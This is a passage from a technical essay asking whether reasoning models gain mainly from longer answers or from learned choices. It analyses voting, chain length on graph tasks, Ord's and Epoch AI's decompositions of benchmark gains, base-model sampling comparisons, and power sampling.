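The order of work also matters when the budget is smaller. With 175 units, giving one unit to every problem solves the 50 easy ones and leaves 75 units. Using these on one hard problem at a time solves 25 more, while spreading them evenly over the hard problems solves none. Bae's result that a system should attempt unsolved problems in turn does not apply here, because it assumes independent attempts, where each failure makes success on the next attempt look less likely. Here, each further unit brings a hard problem closer to its solution, much as a long chain of thought builds on its earlier steps.

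Recognising the hard problems in advance would help somewhat at this smaller budget. The system could solve the 50 easy problems with 50 units and 31 hard ones with 124, for a total of 81 problems instead of 75. At 250 units, recognising them would not help, because stopping at success already solves every problem.

Stopping at success requires no learning. It is a fixed rule that a programmer can write in a few lines, even though the amount of computation it uses varies from problem to problem. Adapting to results is therefore not evidence of a learned policy. Zuo and Zhu (2025) tested such a rule on real models in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*. In each round, their program samples new answers to every open problem and closes a problem when an answer's score reaches a set threshold. With the same total number of samples, it beat an equal split by up to 11.10 points on MATH-500,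 a set of competition problems, and by up to 10.82 on AIME 2025. They trained no additional model to divide the budget.

However, the rule depends on its checker, which used either the known correct answers or a trained scorer. Bae found that dividing attempts well still helped when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers, but the benefit nearly vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. On a problem the model solves 2% of the time, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers would let through about five wrong answers for every two right ones. A reasoning model working on a new mathematics problem usually has no outside checker, so it has to judge its own progress. A learned policy could do better here than the script if training has made that judgement reliable.

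### Voting and shared errors

Without a checker, a fixed procedure can still vote. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and each of *N* samples, with *N* odd, is independently right with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

For *p* = 0.6 and five votes, the probabilities of getting exactly three, four and five correct samples are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is correct 68.3% of the time. For *p* = 0.4, the same calculation gives 31.7%. With 25 votes, the chances are about 85% for *p* = 0.6 and 15% for *p* = 0.4.

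Voting therefore amplifies the model's existing tendency on each problem. If half of a set of problems have *p* = 0.6 and the other half have *p* = 0.4, a single sample and a vote of any size both solve 50% of them.

Errors can also be correlated across a set of problems, even though the model generates each sample without seeing the others. A misleading question misleads most of the samples, so one wrong sample makes it more likely that the rest are wrong too. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, include this in a simplified mathematical model of when voting beats longer thinking at equal budget. In their main example, all *N* samples share a single result with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If each sample fails with probability ε, below one half, the vote fails with probability

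$$E_N = \rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\Pr\left[\text{Bin}(N,1-\varepsilon) \le \tfrac{N-1}{2}\right].$$

The second term shrinks to zero as *N* grows, but the first remains, so voting cannot reduce the failure rate below ρε. Longer thinking also has a minimum failure rate, however long the model thinks. With enough computation, the method with the lower minimum fails less often.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a model whose failure rate after thinking for *b* units is 0.08 + 0.22e⁻ᵇ. One unit gives 16.1%, and the floor is 8%. The two methods have the same floor when ρ is 0.08/0.161, or about 0.497. These failure rates follow from the formulas:

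| Method | One unit | Five units | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call that thinks longer | 16.1% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| Voting, correlation 0.2 | 16.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Voting, correlation 0.8 | 16.1% | 13.5% | 12.9% |

The correlation alone does not determine which method wins, because different patterns of error can produce the same correlation. Suppose the samples fail slightly more than half the time on 19% of the problems and about 8% of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is again about 16% and the correlation about 0.2, but a very large vote now fails on 19% of the problems, and longer thinking wins. The result depends on the share of problems on which most samples are wrong. Researchers can estimate this share directly by drawing many samples per problem and, when there are more than two possible answers, counting the problems on which a wrong answer is more common than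 the right one.

Anchan and Sen proved these results within their model but did not test this comparison in an experiment. Their main experiment tested when to hand a long task over to a fresh agent, which is a different part of the model. They also took the benefit of longer thinking as given. The same benefit curve could describe a reasoning model that picks its own next step or a script that keeps appending "Wait", so a result favoring longer thinking does not by itself support the agency explanation.

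### Many short chains against one long chain

A single long chain can in principle roughly match a vote, and *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) shows that it can also do far better. The paper's task uses a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The model receives the list of connections in random order, a starting point and two possible destinations. It must name the one destination that can be reached from the start, and a random guess is right half the time.

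Their first theorem compares two extremes for graphs with *n* points. One chain whose length grows as a fixed power of *n* can solve every such problem. But for infinitely many sizes, there is a graph on which a majority vote over chains of constant length does barely better than a coin flip, even if the number of chains also grows as a fixed power of *n*.

The negative half assumes that the complexity class L is not contained in the class TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproved. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, including whether two points in a graph are connected. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with majority-vote gates can solve in a constant number of layers, however large the input. The assumption amounts to saying that these circuits cannot decide connectivity.

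The proof relies on a transformer's fixed number of layers, which makes one run of the network correspond closely to a TC⁰ circuit. A chain of ten tokens takes ten runs in a row, which is still a constant number of layers. Running many such chains side by side makes the circuit wider but not deeper, and the final vote adds one more gate. If the vote solved the task reliably, a shallow circuit could decide connectivity, which contradicts the assumption.

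This theorem covers only chains whose length does not grow with the graph. It does not establish how sixteen chains of 1,000 tokens compare with one chain of 16,000 on a problem of ordinary size. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. They give heuristic reasons for this assumption but have not proved that transformers are limited to one such lookup per step.

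The simplest case is a graph made of two separate paths, each with *L* points. Following the path from the start takes at most *L* − 1 lookups and always gives the right answer. A procedure that makes at most (*L* − 2)/2 lookups is right exactly half the time, because it must leave a gap unexamined at the same place in both paths, so its lookups don't determine which beginning belongs with which end.

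In the second case, the "bridge graph", a chain can make more lookups than the shortest route requires and still fail. The graph has *d* junctions in a row, each joined to the next by a short path of length *l* and a long one of length 2*l*. The two paths look the same at first. The shortest route has length *ld*, and a chain with only that many lookups succeeds only if it picks the short path at every junction. The chance of that is at most 1 in 2ᵈ, or about one in a thousand for ten junctions.

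More generally, no procedure that explores outward from the start can do much better than guessing if it makes clearly fewer than 1.5*ld* lookups. The number of these short runs that a majority vote needs grows exponentially with *d*, whereas a single run with slightly more than 2*ld* lookups almost always succeeds when *d* is large.

### Experiments on the graph task

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs that also had dead ends. Each model learned to imitate one kind of written solution. Some solutions listed only the shortest route, while others gave a route that a search had found. The longest recorded a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes, then returns to the last junction with an unexplored branch. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

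On graphs with a depth of five, the model trained on full searches always found a valid route. The model trained on found routes solved 11.16% of problems, and the model trained on shortest routes solved none. The latter two had learned the form of a good answer but could not look far enough ahead to choose the right path at a junction.

The shortest-route model succeeded about as often as a random search would happen to take the shortest route, which at this depth is one time in 768. At that rate, reaching 95% accuracy would take about 1,800 samples, assuming a checker can recognise a valid route and the system guesses when it finds none. For the search-trained model, one longer chain also did better than several chains with a shorter limit, for any given total number of tokens.

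The researchers found a similar pattern in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1. They gave each model 32 randomly labelled versions of one small bridge graph and had it write chains of 4,096 tokens, replacing any attempt to stop with "wait". They then cut the chains at various lengths, asked for an answer and took votes over up to 64 chains. All three models needed about 1,000 tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, and voting hardly helped when the chains were shorter than that.

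The short chains in this test were long chains cut off early. The models spent many of their first tokens describing a plan, so the cut often removed the search. A model that had learned to answer briefly might have needed fewer tokens. The test also had no base model, so it compared two ways of using a reasoning model rather than comparing a learned policy with a fixed procedure.

### The same task with a script

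A scripted breadth-first search also solves the connectivity task. It keeps a list of the points it has reached, takes the next one from the list, adds that point's unvisited neighbours and stops when it reaches a destination. The rule is the same for every graph and involves no training. The positive half of the first theorem relies on this algorithm, showing that a transformer with a long enough chain can carry it out. Long chains beat voting, and reasoning models write long chains, but these results don't establish that the models succeed because they choose their computations well.

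The theorem therefore shows a difference between serial and parallel computation, which corresponds to the step from voting to a fixed loop in the controls described earlier. It does not show that learned choice differs from a fixed procedure.

A script can get this serial depth even from a model that writes only short answers. It can query the model for the neighbours of one point, record them and use them to choose the next query. If each point has only a few neighbours, every answer is short. Many short calls succeed where many short independent chains fail, because each call uses the results of earlier calls.

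On the two-path graph, there is almost nothing to choose because every point has only one unvisited neighbour, so the long chain wins by continuing. On the bridge graph, the procedure that succeeds with slightly more than 2*ld* lookups is again a script. It explores one branch for *l* points and tries another if it finds no junction. No procedure can succeed reliably with clearly fewer than 1.5*ld* lookups. Better choices could therefore save at most about a quarter of the script's lookups here, while replacing votes over short runs with one long run saves an exponential number. The possible saving from better choices is small because the branches look alike at the junction.

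In another experiment, training did improve how a model uses its tokens. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the model that had learned to write found routes on graphs with a depth of three. They sampled its solutions to 500,000 problems, kept those with a valid route and trained the model further on them. After four rounds, its success rate rose from 21.16% to 92.02%. Its chains grew longer, and training reinforced backtracking, which the original examples did not contain. Accuracy also rose at every limit on chain length, so the extra tokens do not explain the whole gain.

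A learned policy beat the model it was trained from at equal length. But it did so by moving towards a longer and simpler search, and the model trained on scripted depth-first searches already solved this task perfectly. Training on successful attempts produced much of what a programmer could have written by hand for this task. Competition mathematics has no script that lists the possible next steps and reliably finds a proof within a practical budget, so a learned policy has more room to improve on fixed procedures there.

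## Released models: how much of the gain comes with longer answers

In the graph experiments, training made a model's chains longer and also raised its accuracy at every fixed length. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of commercial reasoning models, but they can separate the two effects in a similar way using published scores and token counts. The best-known attempt uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, released in early 2025. Its results therefore describe the first generation of reasoning models, and the figures for 2026 models differ in several ways.

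### Ord's decomposition

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined how much of the gain comes from longer answers, which customers pay for with every question, rather than from training, which developers pay for once. He used test results from the research group Epoch AI on MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME).

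Ord first plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy against the average number of tokens it wrote, using Epoch AI's runs of the model with extended thinking turned off and with several token budgets. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of length adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

Ord then added the base model. Anthropic has not said which model that was, so he assumed it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version was a finished chat model that wrote short chains of thought, not a purely pretrained model. It appears as a single point slightly below the line.

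The last step was to extend the line to the base model's length and read off the vertical gap. Let *R(n)* be the trained model's accuracy at *n* tokens and *B(n)* the base model's. If the base model writes *n*₀ tokens and the trained model at its longest setting writes *n*₁, then

$$\underbrace{R(n_1)-B(n_0)}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{R(n_0)-B(n_0)}_{\text{gain at equal tokens}} + \underbrace{R(n_1)-R(n_0)}_{\text{gain from longer answers}}.$$

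Ord's readings, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's. Ord concluded that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from longer answers.

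The gain at equal tokens is the less certain of the two figures. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as many tokens as its predecessor, so nobody measured the trained model at the base model's length and Ord had to extrapolate. On Mock AIME the line rises by about 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling the tokens adds about 9 points, more than twice the 4-point gap he was trying to measure. He notes that the line cannot stay straight near 0% or 100%, but reports that with S-shaped curves the gain at equal tokens is still much smaller than the gain from length.

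### Why Ho and Berg arrived at half

Ord's data came from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Anson Ho and Arden Berg had written two months earlier. They concluded from the same pair of Claude models that training and longer thinking had contributed about equally to the gain.

Part of the disagreement is about which gains to attribute to training. Ho and Berg attributed to training everything the new model gained with extended thinking off. Those answers were already two to three times as long as the old model's, which they mention as a source of uncertainty. Ord attributed the gain from that extra length to longer answers.

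They also expressed the improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the older model's pre-training compute to reach the new score. To estimate it, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to scores within one family of models, then found the compute on that curve that matched the reasoning model's score. For the Claude pair, they estimated a gain of about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. These factors multiply, so splitting a tenfold gain evenly means a factor of about 3.2 from training and another 3.2 from longer thinking.

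The unit matters because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the bottom, where a few points of accuracy represent a large increase in compute. Suppose the base model scored 5% on Mock AIME (an invented figure). Ord's readings then put the trained model at 9% at the base model's length and 54% at its longest setting. His line puts it at about 18% with thinking off and twice the tokens. On a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, the matching amount of compute depends on the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The share of the gain credited to training is then:

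| Where the contribution of training ends | Share of the points | Share on the compute scale |
|---|---|---|
| At the base model's length, as Ord counts (5% to 9%) | 8% | 20% |
| With thinking off, as Ho and Berg count (5% to 18%) | 27% | 46% |

For the same set of scores, Ord's accounting attributes 8% of the gain to training and Ho and Berg's attributes nearly half, though the two analyses differ little on how the models performed.

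### The base model's missing curve

Both analyses have a more serious limit as explanations of why reasoning models score higher. The line on Ord's chart shows how much the trained model, which has learned to write long chains, gains from extra tokens. The base model appears only as a single point, so the chart doesn't show what it would have scored with 30 times as many tokens.

That missing score, *B(n₁)*, allows a second split of the same total:

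$$R(n_1)-B(n_0) = \underbrace{B(n_1)-B(n_0)}_{\text{longer answers, no training}} + \underbrace{R(n_1)-B(n_1)}_{\text{training, at full length}}.$$

With the same invented starting score of 5% and a final score of 54%, the result depends entirely on what the base model could do with the extra tokens:

| Base model's score with 30 times the tokens | Gain from length without training | Gain from training at full length |
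|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 points | 4 points |
| 15% | 10 points | 39 points |
| 5% | 0 points | 49 points |

Every row fits Ord's chart equally well. In the top row, computation explains nearly all of the gain, since the base model needed only more tokens. In the bottom row, extra tokens don't help until training has taught the model to use them. If the bottom row is correct, training is what makes the long chains productive, even though Ord's split counts 45 of the 49 points under length.

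Ord would probably accept this. He writes that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use much longer chains productively, and he was asking about cost. Customers pay for the extra tokens regardless of why they help, so his split is the right one for that question. It measures how much of the gain comes with longer answers, but it gives little evidence about whether the model chooses its computations well.

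Some of the gain from length also comes from the model choosing where to use its computation. A budget of 16,000 tokens is an upper limit, and the model can stop early on any problem. A larger budget raises the average number of tokens used, but it also lets the model use more on problems it has not yet finished. The gain at equal tokens does not isolate the effect of choice either, because more reliable steps or better knowledge would also raise accuracy without adding tokens.

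DeepSeek-AI gained little from voting with GPT-4o, which suggests that an ordinary model's curve can be quite flat. But measuring the missing curve requires experiments on both a base model and the reasoning model trained from it.

### Undisclosed base models and other changes

Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaves open what else had changed. Ord argues that any other improvement would only strengthen his conclusion, because if the true base model was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reinforcement learning contributed even less at equal tokens than his chart suggests. He is right about the gap at equal tokens, but better pre-training may also have made the long chains more productive. Part of the gain from length would then come from pre-training rather than reinforcement learning.

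Other model families have the same problem. Ho and Berg think it very possible that OpenAI built o3, the successor to o1, on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They also note that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1, which was built on an older model. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, so comparing it with R1 understates what such training adds.

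A new model may also need fewer tokens than an older one because it is larger or better pretrained, rather than because it uses its tokens better. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, groups models by training compute. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed roughly ten times as many tokens to reach the same score.

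### Ten thousand times more training

Ord's first essay covers only the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he asks what happens when developers keep adding reinforcement learning. He estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more test-time compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

The estimate comes from two charts of AIME accuracy in OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so matching the test-time gain would take about a ten-thousandfold increase in training compute.

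The figure of 10,000 is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in training, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times as much training. Ord also checked a later chart, which shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as OpenAI scaled up training 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times as much training.

Ord found a similar pattern between generations. By his account, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third of the tokens to reach the same accuracy. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in training, though OpenAI has not published that figure. The later models therefore also improved at equal length. Ord attributes this improvement to reinforcement learning, but if o3 had a better base model than o1, some of the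 threefold reduction in tokens came from the base model.

The slow returns did not matter at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it adds 1% to the compute used for pre-training, a tenfold increase raises that to only 10%. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point. Ord expected most further gains from this kind of training to require many more tokens per answer. He describes longer answers as giving a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent, which is close to the compute explanation. His charts do not test that description, since every curve on them again comes from a trained model.

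### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, more test-time compute often costs less than more reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. A footnote adds that the returns to test-time compute may be even higher than Ord estimates, because he mostly counts longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as best-of-N.

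The reply casts more doubt on the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on slopes read from a handful of points on OpenAI charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. Ord found a later version with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range but adds no data. Training methods also differ in efficiency. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer method improved with compute more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. If OpenAI's training line became twice as steep, the 10,000 would fall to 100. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can vary with the training method.

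Epoch AI also doubts that high costs per answer will last. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at a low effort setting reached about the same accuracy with 5 million.

That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. If the price was higher because the model is larger, the amount of arithmetic also fell by less than the number of tokens. The number of tokens needed for a given score can therefore fall quickly, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the newer model chose its steps better, since o4-mini and GPT-5.2 may differ in size, pre-training and much else. Epoch AI also notes that models are getting better at solving problems without any written reasoning,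 and that reinforcement learning does not seem to drive this trend.

Falling prices are even weaker evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but attributes this partly to hardware and economic forces, neither of which changes how a model reasons.

### Accuracy per token in 2026

Better data are now available from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models at each of their effort settings and publishes the tokens they use. Its main measure, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of many tests, with 30% of the weight in version 4.3 on work as an agent, 20% on coding, 30% on general tasks and 20% on scientific reasoning. This mixture is much broader than Ord's benchmarks. In many of the tasks, the model uses tools and reads the results, so extra tokens can bring in new information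 as well as more thinking.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists scores and tokens per task for two Anthropic models, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds an OpenAI model on a nearly identical version of the index. This table compares them at similar lengths:

| Output tokens per task | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
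|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000–29,000 | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| 61,000 | 50 | 53 | – |
| 73,000–78,000 | 51 | 53 | – |

At about 28,000 tokens per task, the best and worst of these models are 8 points apart, while Opus 5 gains only 6 points when its answers become two and a half times as long. The choice of model can therefore matter more than a large increase in answer length. However, all three are reasoning models, and none is known to be the base of another. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also cost twice as much per token as Opus 5, which may mean they are larger.

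Comparing settings of the same model removes most of these problems. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports that the model scored 45 on version 4.3 of the index with reasoning turned off, using 12 million tokens for the whole index. At maximum effort, Artificial Analysis measured a score of 53 with 60 million tokens. Using five times as many tokens added 8 points, so most of the score did not depend on extended reasoning. Ho and Berg made the same comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without a score for Astra's base model, the comparison cannot show how much training contributed to the 45.

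The gains also shrink faster than Ord's straight lines would suggest. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from a newer version of the index, on which scores are not comparable with those above:

| Effort setting | Output tokens for the whole index | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 |
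| Maximum | 54.3 million | 57 |

The first step adds 9 points for less than twice the tokens. Tripling the tokens after that adds only 5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model's score rises from 38 at low effort to 50 at the second-highest setting, then falls to 49 at the highest. A split like Ord's would therefore depend on the setting chosen as the endpoint, because maximum effort adds many tokens and few points.

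Length still matters a lot for some kinds of work. On GDPval-AA v2, which ranks models by comparing their answers to professional tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 scored 407 Elo points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest, using about eight times as many tokens. On the usual Elo scale, the longer answers would win about 91% of direct comparisons.

Progress from one model to the next has not followed a single pattern either. Fable 5.1 scored 4 points more than Fable 5 but used about 1.7 times as many tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer tokens, though at two and a half times the price per token. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well above its predecessor with roughly the same number of tokens, which *Gemini Takes the Lead* interprets as a sign of a better model rather than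 more computation. Ord's forecast concerned gains from reinforcement learning alone, and the companies have not said how much it contributed to these models' gains. But large improvements have continued without answers becoming ten or a hundred times longer.

The same data do not show what the models do with their tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* explains that most developers of closed models withhold the raw chain of thought and release only a summary, so researchers estimate the chain's length from the number of billed tokens. They cannot tell from that number whether GPT-6 Astra needs fewer tokens than Fable 5.1 because it abandons bad approaches sooner, makes fewer mistakes, or gets more done in each token.

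## Paired checkpoints: searching the base model against training it

Ord's chart doesn't show how the base model scores with more computation, but researchers can measure this on models with open weights. They download checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from before and after reinforcement learning. They then use the earlier checkpoint to search for better answers, for instance by drawing many samples or repeatedly rewriting an answer, and measure how much of the trained model's score this recovers.

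### Many samples and a perfect checker

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of this kind. For mathematics, the starting points were Qwen2.5 and Llama models that had only been pretrained. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open collection of models that went straight from pre-training to RLVR. For programming, the starting models had already had further training, and one had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's output. The starting and trained models were all scored by pass@k.

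With one sample per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of samples *k* grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 samples. Another trained model lost an initial lead of nearly 30 points. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

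Both can happen at once. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two kinds of problem, and training raises the success rate on one kind from 10% to 80% but lowers it on the other from 2% to zero. Average accuracy with one sample rises from 6% to 40%. But the base model overtakes the trained model at 14 samples per problem, and with 256 it solves nearly everything while the trained model solves only half.

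Because lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved seven problems on which its accuracy was below 5%. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. So most of these successes were genuine, though the sample is small.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, these were among the base model's most likely solutions. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already reach, but adds no fundamentally new ones. Training a model to copy a stronger model's long solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every *k*.

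This conclusion is about what a model can write at all, so it is compatible with the agency explanation. A learned policy could still gain by choosing well among continuations that the base model also produces, just as a chess player who already knows every legal move can improve a great deal by choosing better ones.

The crossing of the curves also does not show that extra computation can replace training. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's capacity, not its practical value. They compared the trained model's single answer with the base model's pass@256 and found gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points for six training algorithms. In that comparison, the base model had 256 times as many samples and a perfect checker.

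### Problems that the base model misses

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning for much longer and reported solving tasks on which the base model fails even with many samples. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, describe this work as a reply to the finding that training adds nothing new. If the ProRL result is right, that finding may hold only for the recipes and training lengths that Yue and colleagues tested.

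A model can also start solving new problems during ordinary training while its pass@256 falls overall. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics. Some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 samples became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before training.

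Some of these changes between solvable and unsolvable are probably due to chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, it has a 46% chance of producing no correct answer in 256 samples, so some problems would seem to change even if the same model were tested twice.

Chen and colleagues' explanation for the overall fall starts from how quickly pass@256 saturates. During training, the model attempts each question eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already

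$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1.$$

More training on that question cannot raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions and can make rare solutions to other questions less likely. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

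Chen and colleagues tested this account by updating the model only on questions where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under DeepSeek-AI's formula, the model learns nothing from such questions, but Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1, which makes the failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for other attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise reports that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves.

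A teacher can supply correct solutions that the model does not find itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five starting models, some of which already reasoned at length. They also ran three rounds in which the model first trained on worked solutions to about twenty problems near the edge of its ability, then underwent reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports a similar improvement in pass@*k* on AIME, at every *k* up to 256, from teacher-guided training on 128 problems that the model could not solve before. Because the teachers' solutions add outside knowledge, neither result shows what reinforcement learning can achieve by itself.

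Ordinary RLVR does not always reduce coverage either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report a run that raised single-sample accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still think training mainly made the model more likely to use its best existing solutions.

Their other experiment bears more directly on choice, because a model that decides when to backtrack needs some internal sign that a step has gone wrong. Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect them from the model's internal activity. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a flawed case above a sound one. Across 13 checkpoints and three kinds of mistake, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear improvement during training. So this run did not teach the model to represent errors more clearly.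 Training could still have changed what the model does once it detects an error, but such an effect would be hard to see in a gain of 3.3 points.

### Power sampling

A search can also work without a checker. Karan and Du (2025) reasoned in *Reasoning with Sampling* that if reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's likely solutions more likely, a sampling rule might do that directly. If the base model writes a complete solution *x* with probability *p(x)*, their method aims to draw it with probability proportional to *p(x)*<sup>α</sup>. They set α to 4, so a solution twice as probable as another under the base model becomes sixteen times as probable as the other.

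Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a base model opens with approach A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. The other 60% of the time it opens with approach B, then splits evenly among three continuations, so each of those solutions has a probability of 20%. Low-temperature sampling raises the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power, giving 0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴, and picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling does the same to the probabilities of whole solutions, giving 0.4⁴ against 3 × 0.2⁴, and picks A 84% of the time. It therefore favours an opening that leads to one high-probability solution over an opening that leads to several low-probability ones.

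Nobody can list every possible solution and compute these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. A program has the model write a block of 192 tokens. It picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there. The program accepts the new text *x′* in place of the old text *x* with probability

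$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha} \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

where *q(x′ | x)* is the chance of producing *x′* by rewriting *x*. The second ratio corrects for some texts being easier to reach by rewriting than others. After ten such attempts, the program adds the next block and repeats the process. The procedure needs no training and no answer key, and its rules are the same for every problem.

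Karan and Du compared it with reinforcement learning on several models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results on MATH-500 and on a set of programming problems called HumanEval were:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | Tokens generated per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 600 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | – |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | about 6,000 |
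| Trained model | 78.5% | 53.7% | 671 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 25 of the 29 points that training added. It did better than the trained model on programming, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. The margin was larger for Phi-3.5-mini, an instruction-tuned Microsoft model, which scored 73.2% on HumanEval with power sampling and 13.4% after training. That is weak evidence about training in general, since this run had lowered the model's score from 21.3%.

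The cost comes from all the rewriting. With *N* rewrites per block, a final length of *T* tokens and blocks of *B* tokens, the number of tokens generated is about *NT*²/4*B*. Divided by the length of the answer, this gives

$$\frac{NT}{4B} = \frac{10 \times 679}{4 \times 192} \approx 8.84.$$
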